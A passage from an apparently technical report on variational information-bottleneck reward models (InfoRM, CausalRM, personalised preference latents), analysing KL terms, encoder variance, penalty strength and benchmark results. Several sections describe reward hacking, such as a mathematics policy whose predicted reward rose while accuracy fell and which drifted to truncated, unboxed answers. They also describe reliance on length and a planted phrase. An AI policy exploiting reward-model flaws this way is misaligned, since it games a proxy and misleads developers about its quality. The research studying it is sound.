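Even a correct KL value for one response doesn't determine which mean and width the encoder produced. In one dimension, the KL is the sum of a part that depends only on the mean, $\tfrac12\mu^2$, and a part that depends only on the width, $\tfrac12(\sigma^2 - 1 - \ln\sigma^2)$.

| Mean | Standard deviation | Part from the mean | Part from the width | KL term (nats) |
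|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| −2 | 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the decoder returns this coordinate as the reward. The responses in the first two rows then have average rewards of 2 and −2, so one may be excellent and the other poor even though their KL terms are equal. The response with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a nearly fixed reward of 0, while the one with a standard deviation of 3 has a reward that could easily be −3 or 3. A threshold of 1.5 nats would flag all four. Logging the two parts of the KL term separately requires no extra computation and at least distinguishes a latent with a shifted mean from one with an unusual standard deviation.

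The part from the mean makes it hard to use the KL term during reinforcement learning as a warning that the policy is exploiting an error in the reward model. With a one-dimensional linear decoder of slope $w$ and no constant term, a response with reward $r$ has a mean of $r/w$, which contributes $r^2/(2w^2)$ to the KL term. At a slope of 1, raising the reward from 1 to 3 raises this contribution from 0.5 to 4.5 nats. Training pushes the reward up, so the KL term rises when training succeeds as well as when the policy exploits an error. To show that the KL term adds information beyond the reward, a developer would have to compare responses with similar rewards.

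A KL term of zero is also ambiguous. If it is zero for every input, the latent is independent of the input, a failure known as posterior collapse. If it is zero for one response in a model that otherwise works, the encoder's output for that response equals the prior. This can happen because the response is average or because the encoder does not capture its distinctive features.

### The width of the Gaussian as a measure of doubt

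The balance between the comparison loss and the KL term determines the encoder's standard deviation for a response, so that standard deviation is not necessarily an error bar. The short calculation below derives its value for comparisons. The calculation is an original illustration, not a published result about reward models. It is a special case of a formula that Kumar and Poole (2020) derived for variational autoencoders in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*.

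Take a latent with one dimension and a linear reward with slope $w$. Hold both means fixed, and let $p$ be the Bradley-Terry probability that the decoder computes from them. Noise with variance $v$ in one response's latent adds variance $w^2v$ to the margin between the rewards. If the noise is small, the average increase in the comparison loss is half of this variance multiplied by the curvature of the loss, which is $p(1-p)$. The terms that depend on $v$ are then

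$$\tfrac12\,p(1-p)\,w^2 v + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\left(v - 1 - \ln v\right).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $v$ to zero gives

$$v = \frac{\beta}{\beta + p(1-p)\,w^2}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and $w = 1$, the formula gives these variances:

| Margin between the mean rewards | Predicted probability | Best variance, small-noise formula | Best variance, noise averaged numerically |
|---|---|---|---|
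| 0 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

The variance is smallest for the pair with the least certain prediction and largest for the clearest pair. This is the opposite of an error bar, which would be widest for the least certain pair. Noise in the margin changes the prediction most when the probability is near 0.5, so training keeps the variance small there. At a margin of 4, even a lot of noise barely changes the prediction, so training favors a wider Gaussian, which has a lower KL penalty.

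The person's choice does not appear in the formula either, because the logistic loss has the same curvature whichever response the person preferred. A margin of 4 therefore gives a variance of 0.85 whether it favours the right answer or the wrong one. Under these assumptions, you cannot tell from the widths whether a confident prediction rests on padding.

The variance of the latent Gaussian depends on the decoder's slope as well as on the prediction. Raising the slope $w$ from 1 to 10 lowers the variance $v$ for an even pair from 0.29 to 0.004, but raises the noise in the reward, $w^2v$, from 0.29 to 0.40. Widths from two models, or from two dimensions of one model, are therefore comparable only after each is multiplied by its decoder slope.

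### Limits of the calculation

The small-noise assumption is the easiest to check. Kumar and Poole point out that such an expansion is accurate when the noise is small, as it is for small $\beta$, or when the higher derivatives of the log probability are small. In their image models, the approximate objective stayed close to the exact one over a fairly wide range of $\beta$. For the comparison loss, the exact condition has the same form, with $p(1-p)$ averaged over the noise. The last column of the table gives the numerical solution of that condition. The variances shift by up to about 0.1, and the order stays the same.

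If the decoder is a nonlinear network built from piecewise-linear functions such as ReLU, its local slope can replace $w$ because, as Kumar and Poole note, such a network has almost no curvature. In a latent with many dimensions and independent noise, the formula applies to each dimension separately, using that dimension's slope. Decoders with smoother functions add terms that the formula leaves out.

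The assumption that each response can have its own best variance is harder to defend. Kumar and Poole make the same assumption when they solve for the best covariance. In a reward model, one encoder head produces the widths of all responses, and it processes each response without its opponent. At best, it can use the average of $p(1-p)$ over the opponents that a response meets in the data. A response that meets an equal opponent half of the time and an opponent that trails it by 4 the other half would have a variance of about 0.43. A single pass through the data may also end before the widths settle, and the means move during training. A trained encoder could therefore show some other pattern of widths. The calculation shows only that the loss itself does not make the width an error bar.

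### Encoder variance and uncertainty about the reward function

The formula for $v$ does not include the number of comparisons. Duplicating every comparison in the dataset leaves the average loss, and therefore the best variance, unchanged. Model uncertainty, by contrast, should shrink as data arrives.

A simple Bayesian model can quantify the contrast. Suppose the reward is an unknown weight multiplied by one known feature of the response, and the weight has a standard Gaussian prior. Each comparison is between two responses whose features differ by 1, and people split evenly between them. After $n$ comparisons, the weight's posterior variance is $1/(1 + n/4)$ under the usual Gaussian approximation.

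| Comparisons | Remaining variance of the reward weight | Best encoder variance at $\beta = 0.1$, $w = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| 100 | 0.038 | 0.286 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.286 |

The agreement at ten comparisons follows from the formula for $v$. Dividing its numerator and denominator by $\beta$ gives $1/(1 + p(1-p)w^2/\beta)$, which has $1/\beta$ where the Bayesian formula has the number of comparisons. An encoder trained with $\beta = 0.1$ therefore has the width that would suit a dataset of ten comparisons, regardless of how many it was trained on.

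Setting $\beta$ to one over the size of the dataset would not turn the width into model uncertainty, because the encoder's variance would still describe noise that the model adds to the latent of one response. The encoder and decoder weights would still have single fixed values. The Bayesian variance describes doubt about the reward function, in which each weight affects the rewards of many responses.

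The difference is clearest for a kind of response that the data doesn't include. Suppose the Bayesian model has a second feature, present only in legal contracts, with its own unknown weight. After a thousand comparisons between ordinary prose answers, the variance of the prose weight is 0.004, but the variance of the contract weight is still 1 because no comparison has involved it. That unchanged variance shows that the model has learned nothing about contracts. The loss in *InfoRM* is an average over the training pairs, which include no contracts, so it doesn't constrain the width that the encoder outputs for one.

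### What the encoder outputs for unfamiliar text

The linear encoder head computes each mean by multiplying the language model's hidden vector by a row of weights. Suppose the hidden vectors of the training texts have no component along some direction, but a contract's hidden vector has a component of 1. Adding 5 to the row's weight in that direction leaves the training outputs and training loss unchanged, but moves the contract's mean by 5. If that mean was 0 before, the KL term rises by 12.5 nats. The same change to the row that produces the width could raise a standard deviation from 0.1 to 3.

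Plain gradient descent would never adjust that weight, because the gradient for a row is a weighted sum of the training texts' hidden vectors, and none of them has a component in that direction. The weight keeps its random initial value, which partly determines the encoder's output for a contract. Real hidden vectors probably vary at least slightly in every direction, so the effect is a matter of degree. Training the language model along with the head changes the hidden vectors but adds no term to the loss for contracts.

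Some statistical models have a built-in response to unfamiliar inputs. A Gaussian process, for example, predicts by comparing each new input with the training inputs, and with the usual kernels its uncertainty returns to its prior level far from the training data. *A Rate-Distortion View of Uncertainty Quantification* (Apostolopoulou et al., 2024) describes this sensitivity to distance as natural to Gaussian processes and often missing from deep networks. An encoder computes its Gaussian from the new text and its weights, without comparing that text with the training texts.

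The KL penalty acts only on training inputs, so it does not guarantee that the encoder will fall back on the prior for unfamiliar responses. If the encoder did, the least familiar responses would have a wide Gaussian and a KL term of zero, the lowest possible value, and anyone who treats a high KL term as a warning would miss them.

### Why a compressed latent might still give a warning

The argument for using the latent as a warning relies on its position and needs no assumption about its width. The KL term adds a penalty of $\tfrac12\mu^2$ for every displaced mean, so during training the encoder moves a latent away from the origin only for features that help to predict people's choices. Familiar responses then occupy a compact region. A response can land outside it by pushing one of those features to an extreme or combining them in a way that never occurred in the data. For example, if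 a policy has learned to raise its reward by padding its answers far beyond the length of anything in the comparisons, its latents should lie far out in the direction that encodes length. An ordinary reward model has no such penalty, and its hidden vectors may be so scattered that an outlier means little. *InfoRM* reports this contrast, and Miao and colleagues cite work in other fields where bottleneck latents helped to detect anomalies.

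Alemi, Fischer and Dillon (2018), in *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck*, propose using the KL term of a single input to measure how unfamiliar it is. They trained a classifier on small pictures of clothing, and the KL term separated those pictures from unfamiliar images better than the uncertainty of the classifier's predictions did. The two measures also picked out different pictures. Some had a low KL term but an uncertain label, such as ordinary-looking items that could belong to either of two classes. A handbag with an unusually long handle had a high KL term, but the classifier confidently and correctly labelled it a handbag, so an unfamiliar input is not necessarily misjudged. For a reward model, the corresponding distinction would be between a familiar question that divides people and a kind of answer that the model has not seen.

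Unlike the prior in *InfoRM*, theirs was a mixture of 200 Gaussians in three dimensions, trained together with the encoder, so it could take the shape of the training latents. The KL term then measures roughly how rare a latent is in the training data. With a fixed standard Gaussian, it measures distance from the origin, where there may be no training data. Suppose good responses have a mean of 1.5 in some dimension and poor ones a mean of −1.5, all with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each has a KL term of 1.4. An unfamiliar response that the encoder places at 0 with the same standard deviation has a KL term of 0.3, lower than that of any familiar response. Miao and colleagues instead use the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the mean of a reference set, scaled by how much the set varies in each direction (its covariance). This corrects for the set's location and spread, but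 it also measures from a single centre, which in this example would be 0 as well.

Apostolopoulou and colleagues address this by replacing the single prior with a codebook, a small collection of learned distributions that summarise the training encodings. They argue that one distribution is usually not enough for complex data. They measure uncertainty about a new input as its expected distance from the codebook. In the example, a codebook with one entry for good responses and one for poor ones would put the unfamiliar response 4.5 nats from each entry, while every familiar response would match its own entry exactly.

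However, a better reference distribution cannot restore information the encoder has discarded. If contracts differ from prose mainly in features that never helped to predict a choice in the training data, an effective bottleneck discards those features and encodes the contract close to the prose answers. Researchers who study distance-based uncertainty call this feature collapse. Two responses with the same means and standard deviations have the same KL term, the same Mahalanobis distance and the same distance from any codebook. Apostolopoulou and colleagues expect the bottleneck to help against collapse because it trains the network to keep informative features, but it keeps only features that are informative about the training labels. Raising $\beta$ packs the familiar responses closer together, which makes an outlier stand out more, but it also removes more of the features that could make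 a contract an outlier.

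## Choosing the penalty strength and checking the reward

The weight $\beta$ controls how strongly the KL term penalizes information in the latent. If $\beta$ is too low, the encoder keeps misleading cues along with information about what people care about, and if it is too high, the encoder starts to lose that information as well. Developers usually pick $\beta$ by training several reward models with different values and comparing them. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset is a poor basis for that comparison because serious mistakes can leave it almost unchanged.

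### A penalty that is too weak

When $\beta$ is very small, the encoder can keep any detail of the text that lowers the comparison loss even slightly. Some of these details are coincidences in the training pairs, such as a name that appears in several preferred answers. They don't help on new pairs, so the held-out comparison loss is well above the training loss.

Misleading cues like length are harder to notice. They also predict the held-out choices, because the same annotators made those choices, so held-out accuracy stays high. A developer can expose a reward model's reliance on length by padding the rejected responses with empty phrases until they are longer than the preferred ones.

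*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* introduces CausalRM, a reward model that splits the latent into a causal part, which determines the reward, and a second part for everything else. In the paper's tests, removing the KL term from the causal part lowered the share of mathematics pairs that the model ranked correctly from 70.1% to 67.3% on test sets like the training data, and from 85.6% to 81.1% on other test sets.

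### A penalty that is too strong

When $\beta$ is very large, the encoder outputs the prior for every response, which is called posterior collapse. Expanding the loss around the collapsed state gives the value of $\beta$ at which collapse starts. This calculation assumes one latent dimension and a linear decoder with slope $w$. Like the earlier calculation of the encoder's width, it is an illustration original to this report.

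Take any feature of a response and scale it to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over all responses. Let $D$ be its average in preferred responses minus its average in rejected ones. Suppose the encoder begins to represent the feature with a mean of $m$ times its value, where $m$ is small, and keeps a standard deviation of 1. The average loss then changes by about

$$-\tfrac12\,w\,m\,D + \tfrac14\,w^2 + \beta\,m^2.$$

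The first term is the gain from better predictions, the second is the cost of noise in the reward, and the third is the KL penalty for the two responses. The best slope is $w = mD$, which leaves a change of $m^2(\beta - D^2/4)$. The encoder therefore gains by representing the feature only if

$$\beta < \frac{D^2}{4}.$$

$D$ can't exceed 2, so this limit is never above 1, and on real data it is much lower. For example, suppose an ordinary reward model ranks 73% of pairs correctly, and the scores of preferred and rejected responses are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. Using the score as the feature then gives a $D$ of about 0.8 and a limit of about 0.16. A developer can estimate $D$ from an ordinary reward model's held-out scores before training a bottleneck.

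The limit applies to the best combination of features, not to each feature separately. Once the encoder uses a dimension for a strong feature, it can add weaker ones to the same dimension with little extra KL penalty. Below the limit, raising $\beta$ mostly shrinks the differences between the means.

Accuracy is slow to show this because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score leaves accuracy unchanged, but it usually raises the comparison loss if the original probabilities were well calibrated. Accuracy also changes little when the model gets worse on rare kinds of pairs. If one kind makes up 2% of all pairs and the model goes from ranking them perfectly to guessing, accuracy falls by only one percentage point.

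| Measurement | $\beta$ too small | $\beta$ too large |
|---|---|---|
| Average KL in each dimension | High in many dimensions | Close to 0 in every dimension |
| Standard deviations | Far below 1 in many dimensions | Close to 1 |
| Held-out comparison loss | Well above the training loss | Close to the training loss, with both approaching 0.69 |
| Held-out accuracy, same dataset | Often still high | Steady at first, then falls towards 50% |
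| Accuracy on other data | Falls where a misleading cue no longer holds | Falls where the lost features matter |

A latent dimension can have a KL above zero and still carry no information about the response if its mean is the same for every response. The variation in each mean across responses is therefore also worth recording.

### Latent size and the published sweep

The comparison loss depends on only one number per response, the score. With a linear decoder, the KL penalty is lowest when the latent encodes that number in a single dimension. Spreading it over several dimensions leaves the reward noise and the penalty on the means unchanged, but the KL term then penalizes a narrow Gaussian in each of them. The number of latent dimensions is therefore an upper limit on how many the encoder uses, and a 128-dimensional latent in which only a few means vary is not necessarily faulty.

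*InfoRM* tried latents with 32, 64 and 128 dimensions and $\beta$ values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. For each setting, the researchers trained a policy against the reward model. GPT-4 then compared the policy's answers with those of the SFT model on Anthropic-Harmless, the part of Anthropic's comparison data that concerns harmful requests. Excluding ties, the policy won most often with 128 dimensions and $\beta = 0.1$.

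Both winning values are the largest in their ranges, so the sweep doesn't show where performance peaks. If the limit of about 0.16 applies and the code sums the KL term over dimensions, $\beta$ can't rise much above 0.1 before collapse. If the code averages over the 128 dimensions instead, $\beta$ could rise more than a hundredfold. The sweep also covers only one dataset, and its description mentions no repeated runs.

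As further support, *InfoRM* reports that at these settings the policy's responses stayed closest to the SFT model's in the latent space. But a larger $\beta$ pulls the means together, so the distance would shrink even if the policies behaved identically. For a new dataset, 128 and 0.1 are better treated as one point in a wider search.

### Accuracy within and outside the training distribution

Miao and colleagues trained standard and InfoRM reward models from four language models, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The table gives the percentage of test items that each reward model ranked correctly, with the standard model first. The first four test sets come from outside the training distribution.

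| Test set | Llama2-7B | Llama3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 64.9 → 68.7 | 68.9 → 71.2 | 70.0 → 72.1 | 77.3 → 78.5 |
| RM-Bench | 62.1 → 63.3 | 61.1 → 61.5 | 61.8 → 62.2 | 65.6 → 66.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 40.6 → 46.9 | 44.0 → 45.3 | 47.9 → 50.4 | 53.9 → 54.5 |
| HelpSteer | 57.6 → 60.2 | 59.8 → 62.7 | 60.3 → 61.1 | 59.7 → 62.3 |
| Anthropic-Helpful | 73.6 → 73.7 | 73.4 → 73.6 | 73.7 → 73.6 | 74.7 → 74.4 |
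| Anthropic-Harmless | 72.3 → 72.7 | 70.3 → 72.8 | 73.6 → 73.4 | 73.6 → 73.2 |

InfoRM did better in all sixteen comparisons outside the training distribution, by 0.4 to 6.2 points. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* trained InfoRM three times on dialogue data and found that InfoRM's accuracy on unfamiliar test sets had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.9 points. The smallest gains could therefore be due to chance, but the larger ones are well beyond that variation.

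On the Anthropic test sets, the differences are below half a point except for Llama3-8B on harmlessness. Disagreement between annotators may explain why they are so small. If annotators choose the more popular response in a pair with probability $p$, two of them agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. The agreement of about 63% reported for this dataset corresponds to a $p$ of about 0.755 if $p$ is the same for every pair, and to a lower average if it varies. Even a perfect model of the annotators could then match at most about 75.5% of the labels, so reward models that already reach 73% or 74% have little room to improve.

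The causal study also used Qwen2.5-7B and the Anthropic comparisons, but its dialogue results are less favourable to InfoRM. On its four unfamiliar dialogue test sets, InfoRM averaged 59.8% and the standard model 59.7%. InfoRM gained 3.4 points on TruthfulQA and 2.3 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons, but lost 1.5 on MT-Bench and 3.8 on SHP. The bottleneck's effect on unfamiliar data therefore depends on the kind of data.

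### Results after reinforcement learning

*InfoRM* first tested the reward under reinforcement learning in a 2024 simulation. A gold reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter chatbot Vicuna ranked pairs of responses from a much smaller language model, Pythia-1.4B. The researchers trained reward models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on these rankings, then optimised Pythia-1.4B against each one. In one version, they reversed 25% of the rankings before training the reward models.

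With a standard reward model, the learned score kept rising while the gold score fell. Both scores kept rising with InfoRM, whether or not the wrong labels were included. A policy KL penalty made training on the standard reward more stable, but penalties stronger than 0.001 lowered the final gold score, and InfoRM gave a higher final gold score at every strength tested. Taking the reinforcement learning prompts from a different dataset lowered the gold score much more with the standard reward model than with InfoRM.

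Reversing labels at random tests only one kind of error. No feature of the text predicts which labels are wrong, so the reward model does best by ignoring the noise. But if human annotators share a preference for longer responses, length predicts their labels even though it is a misleading sign of quality.

Miao and colleagues tested larger models trained on human comparisons and used GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives the percentages of GPT-4's comparisons that InfoRM's policy won and lost, and the rest are ties. The ensemble averages the scores of several reward models.

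| Language model | Prompts | Against standard | Against ensemble | Against standard with policy KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | Helpful | 58.5 / 13.9 | 49.2 / 15.3 | 64.4 / 9.9 |
| | Harmless | 63.6 / 7.6 | 54.3 / 11.8 | 34.9 / 28.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Helpful | 75.5 / 8.6 | 40.3 / 20.2 | 70.5 / 9.1 |
| | Harmless | 68.6 / 9.5 | 45.6 / 28.1 | 37.6 / 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Helpful | 71.1 / 13.4 | 34.8 / 22.0 | 62.1 / 14.7 |
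| | Harmless | 69.7 / 5.9 | 49.6 / 19.9 | 29.7 / 37.8 |
| Llama3-8B | Helpful | 40.5 / 20.1 | 37.3 / 21.3 | 63.1 / 12.1 |
| | Harmless | 69.2 / 6.5 | 52.7 / 11.7 | 25.1 / 27.3 |

InfoRM won more often than it lost against the standard model and the ensemble in every row. The last column is more useful to most developers because they normally apply a policy KL penalty. There InfoRM kept a large lead on helpfulness prompts, but on harmlessness prompts it led slightly for two language models and trailed for the other two. Miao and colleagues found that InfoRM's policy got worse late in training on these prompts, and an extra penalty on latent distance restored its lead. The mix of prompts also seems to matter. In a run with two helpfulness prompts for every harmlessness prompt, instead of equal numbers, InfoRM beat the same kind of opponent on harmlessness by 44.4% to 11.4%.

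GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time, which reduces the effect of any preference for the first or second position. But *InfoRM* notes that the win rates also depend on the structure of the judge's prompt.

The causal study gives only indirect evidence that InfoRM has an advantage over the standard model in dialogue, because it compares each model's policy with the one trained on CausalRM. With Qwen3-Max as the judge, CausalRM's policy beat the standard model's by 54.8% to 12.1% on familiar prompts and 51.3% to 16.1% on unfamiliar ones. Its leads over InfoRM's policy were smaller, at 45.5% to 16.9% and 38.7% to 19.5%, so InfoRM was the stronger opponent on both sets of prompts. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge, however, CausalRM's leads over the two on familiar prompts were almost equal, at about 39 points each.

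### The failure on mathematics

The same study, published in January 2026, also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B against several reward models for mathematics. It ran InfoRM with 128 dimensions and a $\beta$ of 0.1, as *InfoRM* recommends. Another reward model, GoalRM, adds a contrastive loss that separates the hidden vectors of preferred and rejected responses. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the average for GSM8K and MATH, the sources of the training problems, followed by the average for five other test sets.

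| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly (%) | Final answers correct after reinforcement learning (%) | Score falls when a correct answer becomes wrong (% of cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 66.9 / 80.0 | – |
| Standard | 67.9 / 83.0 | 67.8 / 83.1 | 65.0 |
| InfoRM | 66.1 / 82.5 | 48.0 / 49.9 | 29.1 |
| GoalRM | 68.3 / 82.2 | 72.5 / 88.5 | 70.1 |
| CausalRM | 70.1 / 85.6 | 74.0 / 89.6 | 86.1 |

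Training against InfoRM left the language model much worse than it was before reinforcement learning. On MATH alone, its accuracy fell from 53.3% to 24.9%. Predicted reward and true accuracy diverged during training, as they do in reward hacking. The policy increasingly wrote truncated or incomplete solutions without the final answer in the required box. In one example, it wrote program code and stopped. A solution with no readable answer counts as wrong, so the drop includes formatting failures as well as any real loss of mathematical skill, and the study doesn't separate the two.

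InfoRM's held-out accuracy at ranking pairs was only 1.8 and 0.5 points below the standard model's. The last column of the table comes from a test that separated the models much more clearly. The researchers replaced only the final answer in correct solutions with a wrong one and scored them again. InfoRM's score fell in just 29.1% of cases. When they instead corrected a wrong final answer, its score rose in 27.6%. InfoRM can therefore rank whole solutions fairly well even though its score often fails to move in the right direction when only the final answer changes.

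The study doesn't fully explain why the format information was lost, but the training pairs suggest a reason. Each pair contrasts a correct solution with an incorrect one. If almost all the solutions contain a boxed answer, the box doesn't help predict which solution is preferred, and a strong KL penalty removes information about the box that the encoder would otherwise keep. A direct test would be to delete the box from correct solutions and see whether the score falls.

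The penalty may also have been too strong for this task. InfoRM's settings came from dialogue data, and the study doesn't report retuning them for mathematics. CausalRM uses a weight of 0.001 for the KL term on its causal latent, and 0.01 was among the extreme values that lowered accuracy in its sweep. There is some doubt about which weight the InfoRM run used, though, because the study reports exactly the same accuracies for InfoRM and for a single-latent version of CausalRM, whose description implies a weight of 0.001.

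The failure shows that settings tuned on one task can fail badly on another, so a developer should test them with a short round of reinforcement learning before relying on them. It isn't an argument against bottlenecks in general, because CausalRM also contains one and gave the best results.

### Whether the latent filters out length

According to *InfoRM*, the bottleneck removes information that is irrelevant to human preferences. The main evidence is that, on a dozen datasets, policies trained against InfoRM wrote much shorter answers during reinforcement learning than policies trained against a standard reward model. The InfoRM policies also refused fewer harmless requests.

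We would expect shorter answers if the latent had dropped information about length, but they could have other causes. A policy that changes less during training will also lengthen its answers less. A reward model that scores short answers higher would also produce shorter answers, and it would need information about length.

The mathematics experiments support that last possibility. In the causal study, the reward models other than CausalRM tended to give longer solutions lower scores. Across preferred solutions grouped by length, the groups' average normalised rewards had a standard deviation of 0.14 for the single-latent model equivalent to InfoRM and 0.03 for CausalRM. Longer solutions may belong to harder problems, which could account for some of the variation, but the result is still hard to reconcile with a latent that has discarded length.

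A second experiment in the study planted a misleading cue. The researchers put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the preferred dialogue responses and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, they added it to both kinds equally often. Compared with training and testing on clean data, average accuracy on the familiar test sets fell by 11.4 points for the standard model and 4.0 points for InfoRM. The bottleneck made the reward model much less dependent on the phrase but didn't eliminate the effect. One reason is that, by the formula for $\beta$, this cue's $D$ of 1.2 gives it a limit of 0.36, so at a $\beta$ of 0.1 the encoder still gains by representing it.

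A probe would test the filtering claim directly. This small model is trained to predict a property, such as the logarithm of a response's length, from the latents of one set of responses, and is then tested on another set. For comparison, the developer should train the same kind of probe on the hidden vectors of a standard reward model, reduced to the same number of dimensions. Better answers are often longer, so the reward alone will predict length to some extent. The developer should therefore measure how much better the latent predicts length than the reward does.

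The probe's result also depends on whether it uses the means or the sampled latents. Suppose the mean of one dimension varies with length, with a standard deviation of only 0.05, while the encoder's noise has a standard deviation of 1. A sampled latent then carries about 0.001 nats of information about length, and the KL penalty is negligible, but the mean still reveals the length exactly. If the developer scores responses from the mean, the probe should use the mean too.

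A probe may find length in the latent even if the reward doesn't depend on it, because the decoder may not use that information. To check, the developer can add padding to responses without changing their content and score them again. If the probe finds length but the padding leaves the score unchanged, the bottleneck has not filtered length out and the decoder is not using it. This is weaker protection than filtering length out at the bottleneck, because a later change to the decoder could make the reward depend on length.

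## Encoding a person's preferences instead of a response

A reward model that gives each response a single score ranks responses the same way for everyone, even if half of its users want short answers and half want long ones. Variational preference learning, the method of Poddar and colleagues, adds a latent variable that describes the person. An encoder takes several comparisons by one person and outputs a Gaussian over this latent. The decoder then computes the reward from a response and the latent together, so the same response can get different scores for different people.

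### Training on several choices by one person

Let $D_h$ be a set of comparisons by person $h$, and $q(z\mid D_h)$ the encoder's Gaussian for that set. To predict one of the person's choices, the program draws a latent $z$ from this Gaussian and computes the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln\sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z) - r(x,y_l,z)\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid D_h)\,\|\,\varphi(z)\big).$$

The response encoder in *InfoRM* needs two latents and two KL terms per comparison, but with a preference encoder both responses share one latent. Anything the latent adds equally to both rewards therefore cancels. If the decoder computed $f(x,y) + g(z)$, everyone would get the same ranking. The latent matters only if it changes how some feature of the response, such as its length, affects the reward.

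In the language experiments, a pretrained language model turns each prompt and response into a vector. A small network combines the two vectors of each comparison, and a self-attention layer, which can weight some comparisons more than others, merges the results into the mean and standard deviation of the latent. The decoder is a multilayer perceptron that takes the vector of a new response and the sampled latent. The latent has 512 dimensions with GPT-2 and 1,024 with Llama2-7B. On larger datasets, Poddar and colleagues found it essential to show the encoder each training comparison several times, with a different set of the same person's answers each time.

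The training data must record which comparisons come from the same person, but they don't need to include anything else about that person.

### Scoring responses for a new person

A new person first answers a few questions, each a choice between two responses. The encoder maps these answers to a Gaussian, and the decoder scores new responses using a latent from that Gaussian. No weights change, so adapting to someone takes one pass through the encoder.

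The policy can also use the latent. During reinforcement learning, it receives latents drawn from the prior and learns to raise the reward for each one. After deployment, it receives the latent that the encoder infers for the user. This works only if the encoder gives real users latents that are reasonably likely under the prior, so the KL term has a second purpose. Without it, the encoder could put every user's latent in a region that the policy never saw in training.

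Rewards for different latents can also have very different scales, which makes it harder to train one policy on all of them. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace the raw reward with the average predicted probability that an item beats a sample of alternatives, which lies between 0 and 1 for every person. This gave a higher success rate than the raw reward in their maze task, where a simulated agent has to reach the user's preferred location.

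### Accuracy with simulated and real people

The main tests use simulated users. In the *Pets* dataset, two types of users both like birds most and rabbits least, but disagree about cats and dogs. In UF-P-2, one type always chooses the response that existing ratings score as more helpful, and the other chooses the one they score as more honest. UF-P-4 adds a type that values following instructions and one that values truthfulness. The table shows the percentage of choices that each reward model predicted correctly.

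| Language model | Test data | Plain reward model | Variational preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | *Pets*, cats against dogs only | 63.3 | 100 |
| GPT-2 | UF-P-2 | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| GPT-2 | UF-P-4 | 53.5 | 61.5 |
| Llama2-7B | UF-P-2 | 47.2 | 76.4 |

UF-P-2 contains only pairs on which the two types of user disagree, so a model with one ranking for everyone can't do much better than 50%. The gain of 25 to 29 points shows that the encoder can often tell two types apart when it has seen both in training, but not how much a latent would help on ordinary data, where people agree about many pairs. When Poddar and colleagues trained on a single type of user, their method scored 77.2% and the plain model 77.0%.

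The answers don't have to be perfectly consistent. The method still beat the plain model when the researchers reversed 25% of the answers given to the encoder. The advantage disappeared at 50%, where the answers contain no information about the person.

Results on real people are much weaker. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, built a benchmark from 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots, and 723 participants in PRISM. They kept comparisons on which five automated judges strongly disagreed. With Llama-3.2-3B, variational preference learning predicted 56.7% of choices on Chatbot Arena and 58.3% on PRISM. A reward model without personalisation reached 69.0% and 61.7%. It had much more training data, because it could also learn from people who gave too few answers for personalisation,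 so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the latent. It still makes sense for a developer with such data to train the plain model first and check that the latent improves on it.

### Variance and KL as answers accumulate

A response encoder takes the whole response as input, so no further observations of that response could narrow its Gaussian. A few answers from a person reveal only part of their preferences, and more answers would reveal more. The variance of the latent therefore more plausibly measures uncertainty when the encoder represents a person's preferences.

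An exact model with one dimension shows what should happen. Suppose that a person's taste for detail is a number $z$, and that tastes across the population follow the standard Gaussian prior. Each answer measures $z$ with independent Gaussian noise of variance 4. A real comparison gives about this much information if the two responses differ by one unit of detail and the person's choice is close to even. After $n$ answers that add up to $S$, Bayes' rule gives

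$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{1+n/4}, \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{S}{n+4}.$$

| Answers | Variance | KL averaged over people (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The average KL is $-\tfrac12\ln v$, where $v$ is the variance. Averaging the exact Gaussians over the population gives back the prior, so the average KL equals the information that the answers contain about the person, rather than just being an upper bound on it. A high average KL therefore means that the model has extracted a lot of information about people, and a developer who treated it as a warning would distrust the model most where it has the most information about its users.

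For one person, the KL term also depends on how unusual their taste is. Someone whose four answers average 2 gets a mean of 1, a variance of 0.5 and a KL of 0.60. Someone whose twelve answers average 0 gets a mean of 0, a variance of 0.25 and a KL of 0.32. The second person's KL is lower even though their taste is estimated more precisely, as the smaller variance correctly shows.

### Doubt about the person and doubt about the reward

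Even an exact variance measures only uncertainty about the person. In *Pets*, someone who hasn't answered any questions has the widest possible Gaussian, but the model can still predict with confidence that this person prefers birds to rabbits, because everyone in the data does. A developer can measure how much the uncertainty matters for a particular choice by drawing many latents for the person and computing the margin between the two responses for each. A wide spread means that the choice depends on something about this person that the latent leaves uncertain.

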